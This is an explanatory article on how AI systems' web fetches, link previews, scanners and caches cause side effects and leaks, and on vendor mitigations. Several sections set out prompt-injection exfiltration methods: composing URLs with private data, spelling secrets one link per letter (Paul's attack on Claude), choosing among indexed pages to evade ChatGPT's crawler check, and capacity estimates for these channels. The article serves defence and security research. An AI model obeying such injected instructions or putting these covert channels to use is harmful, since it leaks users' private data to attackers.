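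URLScan responded in July 2022 by making the visibility setting more prominent and letting companies set a maximum visibility for all their staff. It also contacted customers with many public scans and began reviewing other firms' integrations. In *Scan Visibility Best Practices* (2022), it asked users to check their submissions for private links and described rules that block certain addresses or delete scans of them.

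Deletion can come too late, though. Apple had asked URLScan to exclude its addresses, but Positive Security still saw new Apple addresses appear in the search results and disappear about ten minutes later. URLScan's chief executive, Johannes Gilger, conceded that such a platform "will always carry the risk of unintended information disclosure" (PortSwigger's *Urlscan.io API unwittingly leaks sensitive URLs, data*).

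The leaks have continued. In *LEAKYLINKS*, Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues collected 2.29 million addresses from the public lists of six scanners between 10 October and 1 November 2025. They opened those that pointed to a specific page and weren't known to be malicious. If access seemed to depend on a key in the link, an AI model judged from a screenshot whether the page showed private information. It flagged 4,417 pages. Of these, 1,861 came from URLScan, about one in 780 of the addresses collected there. The researchers checked 300 flagged pages by hand and agreed with the model on 291.

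Many of these leaks were fairly minor. The largest group, 1,411 pages, consisted of things like unsubscribe forms, which may reveal little more than an email address. But one page showed a traveller's visa and passport details, with controls for editing the application.

URLScan told the researchers that its filters weren't sufficient and that it planned to detect sensitive links automatically. Cloudflare's scanner seems to have changed more. After the researchers reported an earlier round of leaks to Cloudflare, the share of listed addresses that included more than a site's name, and so could contain a patient's number or a password-reset key, fell from about 20% to 1.7%.

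Mustafa and colleagues also tested whether anyone follows the public lists. They submitted links to decoy pages that nobody could plausibly find by guessing. They attributed the first visit to each page to the scanner and excluded it, which left 2,710 visits from 1,081 network addresses. Scanners may have made some of these visits too, but the number of different addresses suggests that outsiders also visited. In 187 visits, the visitor pressed a button, submitted a form or used a menu. One scan can therefore lead strangers to interact with a page that the AI system was only checking.

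About 38% of the visits came from network addresses that a security database listed as suspicious. That doesn't establish what the visitors wanted. Mustafa said "We cannot prove malicious intent" in *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor* (Theobald, 2026), an article from his research centre.

Opening a link doesn't necessarily change anything in the account behind it. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) used their own accounts to test 24 types of links for resetting passwords or showing backup login codes. Visiting the links didn't cancel any codes or create new ones. The main danger with links like these is that the listing lets someone else use them.

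That danger can last for months. Ramadan and colleagues searched scanners, a web archive and text-sharing sites, and found 12,331 links that seemed to expose private data. When they revisited 2,000 of those links after 75 days, 38% still opened without a login. URLScan doesn't promise to keep public scans for any set time, and anyone can report a scan for removal. But removing a scan doesn't delete copies others have made, so the site owner also needs to make the link expire.

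Blocking the AI system's connection to the clinic's website wouldn't prevent any of this. Blocking its connection to URLScan would stop it from submitting links directly. It could still read an existing scan if given a copy, and URLScan doesn't revisit pages to update old scans. However, the system can still cause a scan by including a link in its answer. If the answer reaches the patient through a work email account, the employer's security software may submit the link.

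### Link previews

Many messaging apps also fetch a page when a message links to it, so that they can show the page's title and an image beneath the message. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes this feature, called unfurling, in the workplace chat app Slack and in Discord.

An AI system with no web access can still make another machine fetch a page just by sending a message. If it answers a patient in such an app and includes the address of the clinic's lithium page, the app may open the page immediately. The clinic's log then records a visit, even if the patient never clicks the link or reads the message.

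In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the effect with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can use through messaging apps. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, OpenClaw was exposed by default when used through Telegram. The link preview made the same type of request as a click, so an address that counts votes, like those on Yesilyurt's blog, could record a vote as soon as an AI system mentioned it.

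Willison and PromptArmor worried mainly about prompt injection, because a hostile page can get an AI system to write a web address that contains private data. A link preview then sends the data without anyone clicking.

PromptArmor believes many other AI systems are affected, but its evidence is limited. It set up a website that lets people test their own combination of agent and app and shows which programs fetched previews most often. The results depend on who chose to run the test, so they can't show how common the problem is.

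The site usually records the messaging company's network address, because preview programs such as Slackbot run on that company's servers. If an app made the preview on the patient's phone, the site would record the phone's address instead. Deleting the message doesn't remove the visit from the site's log.

Blocking the AI system's own web connections doesn't stop previews, because the system never contacts the site. Somebody has to switch previews off or keep links out of the system's messages. OpenClaw has a setting to disable them in Telegram, and Willison credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with pointing out that programs posting to Slack can turn them off for their own messages. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to offer such settings for individual chats, so people could keep previews elsewhere.

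### Archiving on request

A web archive keeps dated copies of pages. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. Its Save Page Now tool fetches the page at a given address and returns a permanent link to the new copy. An AI system might use it so that a source it cites will still be available later.

*Save Page Now 2 Public API Docs Draft* (Banos, 2022) describes how the Archive handled a request to save a page. The Archive first checked whether the page was online, then usually opened it in a headless browser and saved its images, scripts and other parts. In the draft's example, saving one blog's home page involved 31 files, 16 of them from other sites, including Twitter. One request to the Archive can therefore add entries to several companies' server logs.

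Since 2019 Save Page Now has also let users save all the pages that the requested page links to, according to Internet Archive's *The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now is New and Improved* (2019). Banos gives a limit of 100 linked pages. If each had as many parts as the example, a single request would make the Archive fetch more than 3,000 files.

The clinic's log would show the Archive's network address. The Archive promises in *Save Pages in the Wayback Machine* not to keep the IP addresses of people who use its web form. Programs that use the data interface Banos describes normally identify themselves with an account, so they are less anonymous to the Archive, but the clinic still doesn't learn who they are.

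The saved page is meant to be public and to outlast the original, unlike a log line. If the AI system saves the newsletter link as the patient pasted it, the copy's public address includes "reader=4471". The page may also contain information meant only for that patient. The links that Ramadan and colleagues flagged include 1,806 from the Wayback Machine.

Saved copies aren't always permanent. Aarhus University's *Internet Archive Save Page Now* warns that the Archive doesn't save pages whose owners forbid crawling, and that it applies these bans retroactively, so an existing copy may become unavailable. Some sites also block the Archive's network addresses, which prevents it from copying them.

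Reading an older copy has a much smaller effect. If the Wayback Machine already has the clinic's lithium page from last year, its servers can return that copy without contacting the clinic. Only the Archive learns of the lookup, and no new public copy appears. But the clinic may have changed its advice since then.

The difference disappears if the system saves a new copy whenever it can't find an old one. It then works like a cache that fetches on a miss, except that it also publishes the result. But repeated requests don't always cause another visit. In 2022 the Archive by default returned an existing copy if it was less than 30 minutes old, and it saved the same address at most ten times a day.

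Designers who want to allow reading but prevent saving can't do so with a network filter that sees only the site's name, because in Banos's draft both functions are on web.archive.org. Saved copies have addresses that begin with "web.archive.org/web/", and requests to save a page go to "web.archive.org/save".

Allowing only GET requests doesn't solve this either, because logged-in users could request a new copy with GET. To separate the two functions, the filter has to check the full URL before the connection is encrypted, for example inside the tool that the AI system uses to open pages. Even this check doesn't cover links sent by email or in Google spreadsheets, which the Archive has also accepted, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. An AI system that can write to a shared spreadsheet might therefore get a page archived when somebody else submits it.

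## Fetches that carry information to a hostile site

A site owner can obtain private information from an AI system without breaking into it, by getting the system to request an address that reveals the information. The site's access log then records the request. One precaution is to let the system open only addresses that already exist, so that it can't write anything into them. OpenAI relied on a version of this idea in 2021. Researchers have since found several ways around it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made their rules stricter.

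### WebGPT and links that already exist

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an early OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions. The system was a version of the language model GPT-3 that used a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a summary of its progress and the text of the current page, and had to respond with a command from a short list. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, open a numbered link, scroll, go back, find words on the page, save a quotation or finish. The browser ignored anything else the model wrote.

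The model picked links by number, so it couldn't write a web address. Nakano and colleagues judged the risk of it exploiting real-world side effects to be "very low", since it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. They worried that a model with access to web forms might, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If a model happened to do this during training, they thought, the training would probably reinforce it.

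The WebGPT paper limits its claim to WebGPT, which seemed far from able to do more than its browser was meant to allow. A capable enough system might find a way. The paper argues that the burden of proof should rise as models improve, even for models that use the web only during training. It also suggests tripwire tests to catch early any model that exploits the side effects of web access.

This was a reasonable argument about WebGPT, but it doesn't show that existing links are harmless. The voting address that Palmer described in 2003 already existed, and opening it cast a vote. Nakano and colleagues were also considering what the model might do to earn a reward, not what a page's author might get it to do. WebGPT had little worth stealing, because most of its questions came from a public Reddit forum. A current AI system may have access to its user's emails, files and past conversations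 when it opens a stranger's page.

### Private data written into an address

The simplest leak requires a system that can compose the web addresses it opens. Suppose a patient has told an AI system that she takes lithium, and later asks it to summarise an article on a hostile website. The article contains a prompt injection, an instruction to open another address on the same site with the user's name and medicines added to the address. If the system obeys, the site's owner can read her name and medicines in the site's log. The second page can be empty, because the information travels in the request. The system then summarises the article as usual, and the patient notices nothing.

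OpenAI points out that the request may also happen in the background, when a system loads an image or previews a link.

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how often this kind of leak succeeds when an assistant has no safeguards. They ran a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, on their own machines and gave it a tool for making web requests. They placed secret data, such as a made-up API key (a password used by programs), in the text it was working with. The user always asked the assistant to summarise a page, which it fetched automatically.

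The hostile instructions were in the page's title, its hidden description, its body or the text of a link. The assistant reached the page either directly or through redirects. The instructions were either to send the secret in one request or to split it across four. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. No requests reached it in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's answer contained no sign of the leak, so someone checking only the answers would have missed it.

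Splitting the secret made individual requests look less suspicious. The first request contained detectable sensitive data in 96.7% of runs when the model was told to send everything at once, but in only 26.3% when it was told to split the secret. The instructions to split were more complicated and failed more often. Averaged over the eight combinations of each type, something reached the attacker in about 99% of single-request runs and 77% of split ones. A run counted as successful if any request arrived, so the 77% doesn't measure how often the attacker received all four parts.

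The researchers then tested defences against the attack with instructions in the page's body, which had succeeded every time. Warning the model not to obey web pages reduced the success rate to 67%. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference on its own, but combining it with the warning reduced the rate to 57%. A list of permitted sites, enforced by software outside the model, stopped every leak.

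That last result was almost certain in advance, because the researchers chose an attacker's site that wasn't on the list. They note that real attackers could use a compromised legitimate site or a redirect from a trusted one. Another filter also stopped every leak, but its blocked words included "collect", which appears in the paper's example of an attacker's address.

The 88% figure shouldn't be applied to Claude or ChatGPT. Lan and colleagues call it a lower bound because they used simple instructions, but they also say their setup favoured the attacker. They suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but developers also train those models to refuse instructions from web pages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that this training defeats most known attempts to make ChatGPT pass on secrets. It also describes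 a 2025 email attack that worked half the time in testing. Training helps, but developers also need limits that still work when a model follows a malicious instruction.

### Anthropic's rule against composed addresses

When Anthropic added a web fetch tool to its API in September 2025, it limited which addresses Claude could open. Willison (2025) explained in *Claude API* that Claude could open addresses from the user's message, a tool run by the developer, or an earlier search or fetch, but not addresses it had composed itself.

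This rule blocks the leak in the patient's case. The hostile article can include the address of a second page, but that address can't contain her medicines because the article's author doesn't know what they are. Claude could add them, but the tool won't open an address that Claude has changed.

Willison found the same restriction when he tried the tool in the Claude app. He considered the ban on composed addresses the most useful part of the design, but noted that developers often paste text from emails or documents into what the software treats as the user's message. The tool then accepts any address in a stranger's email as if the user had supplied it.

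Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* also warned that some risk of leaks remained. If leaks were a concern, it suggested limiting the number of fetches, allowing only sites known to be safe, or turning the tool off. There was no default limit on fetches, so developers had to set one themselves.

### One link per letter

Anthropic's rule stopped Claude from changing an address, but Claude could still choose which links on a page to open. In July, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that those choices were enough to leak private data.

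Ayush Paul, a security researcher, was interested in the Claude app's memory. The app adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to every new one, and Claude can also search older conversations. Paul first asked Claude to open an address on his own website with his name added at the end. The tool blocked the request, as designed.

He then made a page with 26 links, one for each letter, and asked Claude to open the one for the first letter of his name. His server logged a request for "/a". He extended the site so that each page linked to further pages, which the server created on demand. Claude went from "/a" to "/ay" and then "/ayu", and after ten fetches it had spelled out "ayush-paul". It had found each address on the previous page, so it never broke the rule.

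In this test, the user had asked Claude to spell out the name. A real attacker would need the page to persuade Claude to do it. Claude ignored Paul's first, simpler attempts, but he eventually succeeded with a website that looked like a coffee shop's and claimed to need the visitor's identity for a security check. According to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer, and nothing in the conversation alerted the user.

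Paul's site showed the fake check only to visitors with "Claude-User" in their user-agent string, so the trick was harder for people to discover. The same label helps honest site owners recognise AI visitors.

### How much the choice of a link can carry

A choice among 26 links, one for each letter, carries up to log2 26, or about 4.7 bits, so 30 letters carry up to about 141 bits. Seven letters have about 8 billion possible combinations, roughly one for every person alive.

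An address the system writes itself can carry much more. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If 220 of them are free and each can be any of 64 letters, digits and symbols, one fetch carries up to 1,320 bits (220 × 6). Sending the same amount by choosing one of 26 links at each fetch would take 281 fetches. Anthropic's original rule therefore made leaking much slower but didn't prevent it.

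An attacker can also learn private information without having it spelled out. A page with links for 1,000 common first names could reveal a user's name in a single fetch, if the name is on the list. A fetch from a page with two links, one for people who take lithium and one for people who don't, would carry only 1 bit, but that bit could reveal the fact a patient might most want to keep private.

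This also makes limits on the number of fetches less effective. Five fetches can carry up to 23.5 bits if each page has 26 links, and up to almost 50 bits if each has 1,000.

### Anthropic's fix

According to Willison, Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from opening links that it finds in pages it has fetched. Anthropic didn't pay Paul a bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. Baba Aissa (2026) also says that Anthropic has fixed the flaw, in *« Les gens leur confient tout »*, a report on the French technology site Numerama. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* says more cautiously that the change has prevented the attack "for now".

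It isn't clear whether the fix also applies to developers who use the tool through Anthropic's API. The API documentation from June 2026, a month before Paul published his findings, lists addresses from earlier fetches among those that Claude may open. Developers who need the stricter rule should check the current documentation and test the tool.

The fix makes Claude less useful for browsing. If the clinic's home page links to a leaflet on lithium, Claude can't follow the link. It has to find the leaflet through a search, or the patient has to paste in the address. The stricter rule also prevents Claude from voting by opening a poll address it found on Yesilyurt's blog, which the earlier rule allowed.

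Claude can still choose which search results to open. If several of a hostile owner's pages appear in the same results, the owner could learn something from which one Claude opens. This would be harder to exploit than Paul's site, because the owner would first have to get those pages into the results. Claude also writes its own search queries, which can contain private details even if it never opens a page.

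### Addresses that a crawler has already seen

ChatGPT had a similar problem. The news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes an attack called ZombieAgent that made the chatbot leak data one character at a time through addresses that differed only in their last letter or digit.

In January 2026 OpenAI published a different rule for ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, software checks whether an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address isn't in the crawler's index, ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user, who can decide whether to open it.

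The check would have blocked most of the fetches in Paul's test. A crawler might have recorded the first few levels of his site, but it is very unlikely to have recorded the address that spelled out a particular user's name, because there are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter addresses.

OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites instead, but many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so a fetch that starts at a trusted address may end at an attacker's. A strict list would also trigger so many false alarms that users might learn to dismiss the warnings without reading them.

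The rule is meant only to prevent ChatGPT from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. OpenAI says the rule doesn't guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. A user can still approve a dangerous address after seeing the warning.

Public addresses can also contain private data. The clinic's newsletter link with "reader=4471" shouldn't normally be in the crawler's index, so ChatGPT would ask before opening it. But if a security scanner had published the link, the crawler might have found it, and ChatGPT could then open it without asking.

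In March 2026 OpenAI described the wider system, called Safe Url, which checks whether ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to someone else. It also covers pages opened in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits by Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for longer investigations. A check on page addresses alone would miss the searches.

OpenAI compares the model to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the worker, so the employer limits how much the worker can give away. Safe Url is similarly meant to limit the damage after a page has misled the model.

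### Choices among public pages

Johann Rehberger, who reported this kind of leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in 2023, considers the crawler check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his security blog Embrace The Red, he points out that an attacker can still use pages the crawler has already recorded. A fairly large blog probably has at least 36 such pages, one for each letter and digit.

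The owner can assign a character to each page and use a prompt injection to explain the scheme to ChatGPT. None of the addresses contains private data, and all of them existed before the conversation began. The owner learns the secret by seeing which pages ChatGPT opens and in what order. Rehberger says OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its own paper on the rule.

With 1,000 indexed pages, each choice can carry up to about 10 bits. Fifteen choices can carry about 149 bits, slightly more than the 30 letters in the earlier example. The attacker would still have to fool the model and get it to follow a much longer list of meanings without mistakes. Rehberger hadn't recently tested how well ChatGPT resists this, so we know from his argument that the channel exists, but not how easily an attacker could use it.

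Inspecting each address won't reveal the leak, because the addresses look ordinary. Lan and colleagues instead propose software that labels all text from web pages as untrusted and tracks its influence on the model's decisions. If that text influenced a later request, the software could block the request or ask the user first.

This could detect a leak through link choices, but it would also interfere with ordinary research. If an article about lithium mentions kidney damage and the system then searches for kidney damage, an untrusted page has influenced the search. The software would have to distinguish that search from a hostile one, or repeatedly ask the patient for permission.

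### What storing responses changes

Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or preventing the system from opening the same address twice in a session. Either measure would stop a site from receiving repeated requests for the same page.

Suppose a hostile site has one page for each letter and gets a system to spell "lithium" by opening them in order. If the system stores each page it opens, its second request for the I page never reaches the site. The site logs "lithum", which is still easy to decipher. A longer message would lose more letters, but an attacker could avoid repeats by making a separate page for each letter in each position. A 38-letter message would take 988 pages.

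The table below gives the most that the site could learn from the order of the requests in its log, ignoring their timing.

| How the system reads pages | 30 choices among 26 pages | 15 choices among 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the live page every time | 141 bits | 149 bits |
| Stores each page after the first fetch | 90 bits | 149 bits |
| Reads only copies made before the conversation | 0 bits | 0 bits |

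With 26 pages, storing responses after the first fetch cuts the channel's capacity by about a third. With 1,000 pages, it makes almost no difference, because the system rarely needs to open any of them twice. It wouldn't have helped against Paul's site either, where every additional letter led to a new address. Anthropic already stores some fetched pages to make its tool faster, but the storage is automatic and Anthropic may change how it works, so developers can't rely on it to prevent leaks.

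The last row is different because the site receives no requests during the conversation. The crawler may have visited all 1,000 pages a week earlier, but those visits reveal nothing about what the patient later asks. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode uses stored pages for this reason.

A stored page can still contain false information or a prompt injection. If the system fetches the live page whenever it has no stored copy, a hostile site's owner could add new pages and learn which ones the system opens.

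## Cached browsing in ChatGPT and Codex

ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can search the web without contacting any website during the conversation. They read from a cache of pages that OpenAI collected earlier, so a hostile site receives no requests that could carry private data. This protection depends on what the cache does when it has no copy of a page.

### Hits and misses in two kinds of cache

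When a read-only cache has no copy of a page, it only reports the miss. A read-through cache fetches the live page and stores it for later.

Amazon lets developers choose between similar behaviours in Bedrock, a service that runs AI models on Amazon's machines. According to AWS's *Web Search*, if a developer sets "external_web_access" to false, Bedrock's search tool opens pages only from Amazon's cache. If the setting is true, the tool checks the cache first and contacts the site only if it finds no suitable copy.

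Suppose a patient asks an AI system to read the clinic's leaflet on lithium. The table follows that request through both kinds of cache.

| Cache | Has a copy? | What the patient gets | What the clinic logs | What the next reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | yes | the stored leaflet | nothing | the same copy |
| Read-only | no | no leaflet | nothing | no copy |
| Read-through | yes | the stored leaflet | nothing | the same copy |
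| Read-through | no | the live leaflet | a visit | a new copy |

The two caches differ only when they have no copy of the requested page. The read-through cache then fetches the current leaflet for the patient, but the clinic's log records the full address, including "reader=4471" if the link came from the newsletter. In all four cases, the company that runs the cache learns which page the system requested.

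If a prompt injection gets the system to add the patient's medicines to a web address, the cache will almost never have a copy of that page, because nobody has requested that address before. A read-through cache then forwards the request, including the medicines, to the website, while a read-only cache sends nothing. AWS warns developers about this kind of leak and recommends the false setting for sensitive data.

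OpenAI's API has a setting of the same name. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, the setting allows live access by default, and setting it to false limits the tool to stored content. But an older "preview" version of the tool ignores the setting, so a developer who sets it to false there still gets live access.

Anthropic's web fetch tool also reuses stored pages, and fetches the live page if it has no copy. Developers can set the "use_cache" option to false to make the tool ignore stored copies, so that every fetch reaches the site. Anthropic recommends this only when the user asks for current content or the source changes quickly, because it slows the tool down. Leaving the option at true reduces the number of visits, but the tool still fetches pages it hasn't stored, so developers can't use the option to keep requests inside Anthropic's network.

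### Lockdown Mode and offline web search

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for ChatGPT's business, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack, such as executives and security teams. When the setting is on, ChatGPT can browse only cached content, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network".

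Lockdown Mode also turns off other features that could send data out. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and code.

ChatGPT also can't retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary answers. Loading an image from a stranger's server can leak private data through the image's address, just as opening a page can. Users can still upload images and have ChatGPT generate new ones.

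Some organisations get cached browsing without the other restrictions. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that OpenAI can configure it for a whole workspace, and that some regulated customers have it by default. ChatGPT can't retrieve a page if OpenAI has no copy of it, so offline web search is a read-only cache from the user's point of view. On its own, it leaves most other ChatGPT features unchanged, so an administrator who wants to stop all live requests has to check those features separately.

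OpenAI describes offline search more cautiously than it describes Lockdown Mode. It says offline search helps organisations "reduce the chance" that queries go to an outside search provider, depending on how the workspace is configured. Queries can contain private details, so an organisation with strict privacy requirements would need OpenAI to confirm where its queries go. Users can't easily check for themselves, because ChatGPT may not show a label when offline search is on.

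### Injected instructions and connected apps

Lockdown Mode doesn't remove prompt injections from stored pages or uploaded files, and ChatGPT may still follow them. For example, it might follow instructions on a hostile page to give the patient false advice about lithium. Lockdown Mode is meant to stop ChatGPT from then sending her private data to the page's author.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of this approach. He argues that data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing the third usually disrupts the user's work least. He also likes that Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules rather than an AI model to judge each request, since an attacker might fool the model too. But he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect users robustly against a determined attacker.

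Data can also leak through connected apps. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode stops apps from accessing outside services live or making changes when doing so would conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. Suppose an injected instruction tells ChatGPT to copy the patient's list of medicines into a shared document. If an app can write to the document and the attacker can read it, the data leaks even though ChatGPT has browsed only stored pages.

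OpenAI therefore advises administrators against allowing any app to make changes that an attacker might see. It also advises against letting ChatGPT read from untrusted apps, presumably because the app's operator receives whatever ChatGPT puts in the request. Reading from trusted apps is less risky, but it can give ChatGPT more private data that an attacker might want.

OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. It says data could still leak through apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or newly discovered techniques. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat.

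### Codex's four search modes

Codex can run on the user's own computer or in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes disabled, cached and live search modes. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent website about Codex, reports that OpenAI added a fourth mode, indexed, on 22 June 2026.

| Mode | Where queries go | What Codex can open | If there is no stored copy |
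|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | nowhere | nothing | – |
| Cached (the usual default) | OpenAI's stored index | stored pages | Codex can't open the page |
| Indexed | a live search | pages that OpenAI's server approves | depends on the server's approval |
| Live | a live search | any public page | Codex fetches the page |

In cached mode, Codex sends its query to OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't fetch live pages in response. In live mode, outside search operators may receive queries, and site owners may receive page requests.

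Indexed mode lies between the two. Vaughan reports that Codex sends the server a flag called "index_gated_web_access". The name suggests that Codex can open only pages in OpenAI's index, a restriction much like ChatGPT's check for public addresses. If so, Codex could still leak a secret through its choice of indexed pages, which is the weakness Rehberger pointed out in ChatGPT's check.

Vaughan recommends indexed mode to people who use cached mode but sometimes need fresher results. He rates its risk as low, but he is mainly considering whether hostile pages can reach Codex. Switching from cached to indexed mode makes queries less private, because each one goes to a live search. Vaughan also writes that OpenAI has sanitised the pages in its cache. OpenAI says only that cached results reduce exposure to prompt injection, and tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

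The search mode doesn't control network access for the programs that Codex runs. They have none by default, but if the user grants it, a program can contact a website directly even when the search tool reads only stored pages. Some settings that give Codex full access to the computer also change the default search mode to live.

Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT doesn't affect any of this, so someone who turns it on and then works in Codex has to choose the search mode and the programs' network access separately.

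OpenAI allows its own staff only cached search in Codex, according to settings it published in May in a post about running Codex safely (OpenAI, 2026). The settings also block the text-sharing site pastebin.com and require approval before Codex connects to unfamiliar domains. When developers run Codex through Amazon's Bedrock, it also uses only stored content, but from Amazon's cache instead of OpenAI's.

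### Which effects disappear

If ChatGPT reads a stored copy of the lithium leaflet, it adds nothing to the clinic's server log or visitor count. OpenAI's crawler did add a line to the log when it made the copy. ChatGPT also can't vote in a poll like Yesilyurt's by reading a stored copy.

Reading stored text doesn't start an advertising auction either. If the copy includes the words of an old advertisement, ChatGPT may read them, but the advertiser doesn't pay for another impression.

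The operator of a hostile site learns nothing while ChatGPT reads stored pages, but ChatGPT's answer may link to the site, which will log a visit if the patient clicks. If she pastes the answer into Slack, Slack may open the page to make a link preview, even if nobody clicks. Cached browsing doesn't control requests from her browser or other companies' machines.

Whether a query affects search statistics depends on where it goes. If ChatGPT or Codex searches only OpenAI's index, the query can't add an impression to Google Search Console, raise a term in Google Trends or contribute to Google's autocomplete suggestions. Codex's indexed mode doesn't offer this protection, and neither does offline web search in any workspace where queries may still reach an outside search provider.

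OpenAI still receives the query in every mode except disabled. With cached search, it also runs the index, a role that Google or Microsoft might otherwise have had. Lockdown Mode doesn't change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models, which users control through a separate setting.

Employers may keep records too. Companies can export Codex's activity to their own logs, and OpenAI does this for its own staff and includes the text of their prompts. Amazon lets Bedrock customers record who used the search tool, when, and whether a page came from the cache or the live web. Cached browsing therefore hides a query from outsiders, but not necessarily from the AI company or the user's employer.

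### Can a cached lookup cause a later visit?

Cached browsing keeps a lookup from affecting a site only if the lookup doesn't influence what the crawler does next. OpenAI says that how often it refreshes a page depends partly on the page's "popularity", and that new or "rarely accessed" pages may be missing from the cache. This suggests that demand affects crawling, but OpenAI doesn't define either term. Popularity could mean how often ChatGPT users request a page, or how many other websites link to it.

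Anthropic is similarly vague, saying that its fetch cache may change behaviour to suit different "usage patterns". Neither company confirms that reading a stored copy makes its crawler return to the site sooner.

If requesting a cached page can make the crawler revisit it sooner, the site's owner would see only a small change in timing. An attacker who set up 20 pages and watched which ones the crawler revisited early could learn at most 20 bits, one for each page. In practice, one person's requests would be hard to distinguish from everyone else's and from the crawler's ordinary schedule.

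Cache misses could be much more dangerous if OpenAI kept a list of the missing addresses and sent its crawler to fetch them later. If an injected instruction had put the patient's medicines into one of those addresses, the crawler would deliver them to the hostile site hours or days after the conversation, so the cache would delay the leak without reducing it. OpenAI doesn't mention such a list in its help pages on Lockdown Mode and offline search. A list seems unlikely because it would defeat the purpose of Lockdown Mode, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly rule it out.

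A live lookup by one user might also change what others find in the cache. *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search* (Berry, 2025) describes a way to test this through OpenAI's API. The tester asks for a summary of a page with live access off. If OpenAI has no copy, the tester repeats the request with live access on and checks the site's log for a visit from ChatGPT-User. A few minutes later, the tester tries again with live access off. If that request returns a summary, the live visit probably added the page to the cache.

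Berry reports that ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler both seem to supply pages to the cache. He says OpenAI's support staff told him that ChatGPT stores pages to avoid repeated visits by ChatGPT-User. If this is right, even ChatGPT's live search works partly as a read-through cache, and site owners' logs record fewer visits than the number of times ChatGPT reads their pages.

Berry's finding still needs confirmation. He says he ran dozens of tests, but he doesn't publish the individual results. He writes for LLMrefs, which sells tools for tracking how often AI systems cite a site. He doesn't mention repeating the last step from a second account, so his test doesn't show that other users could read the new copy.

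If they could, one live lookup of the newsletter link with "reader=4471" could put the patient's version of the page in a shared cache, where somebody else with the exact address might open it. An outsider could also use cached mode to check whether OpenAI had a copy of an obscure page. Finding one would suggest that somebody had looked it up, although a crawler might have stored it instead. Wicinski describes a similar way of learning about other people's lookups from a DNS resolver.

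Berry also found that ChatGPT-User didn't visit a site when live access was off. That supports OpenAI's claim about requests during a conversation, but it doesn't rule out a later visit by OAI-SearchBot, the search crawler. A better test would use a new page with a long random address that no other page links to. The tester would request it only in cached mode and then watch the server's log for any visitor over several weeks.

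According to Amazon's documentation, its tool fetches a live page if the cache has no copy and the developer allows it. The documentation doesn't specify whether Amazon then keeps that page for other customers. Each AWS region has its own cache, so any such sharing would stay within one region.

### Stale and missing pages

OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page by a certain time. A page may be missing from the cache because its owner blocks crawlers, it requires a login, or its text appears only after a script runs. Pages deep inside a website are harder for the crawler to find, so the clinic's home page is more likely to be in the cache than an old leaflet on lithium.

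The results may not include the date of the copy either. If the clinic corrected its leaflet last week, the patient might receive the old advice with no sign that it is out of date. Anthropic's tool does give developers the time it retrieved a page.

Berry's tests suggest that the age of OpenAI's copies varies widely. In cache-only mode, ChatGPT answered questions about some news stories within hours of the events. It could also read pages that OpenAI had stored more than 30 days earlier.

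Old copies can also cause errors in systems that are allowed to fetch live pages. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's products, gives an example from July in its post *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026). When the post's author asked Claude about a new kind of table in Slack messages, Claude said that a table could have up to 101 rows and 10,000 characters, but Slack's current documentation gave limits of 201 rows and 20,000 characters.

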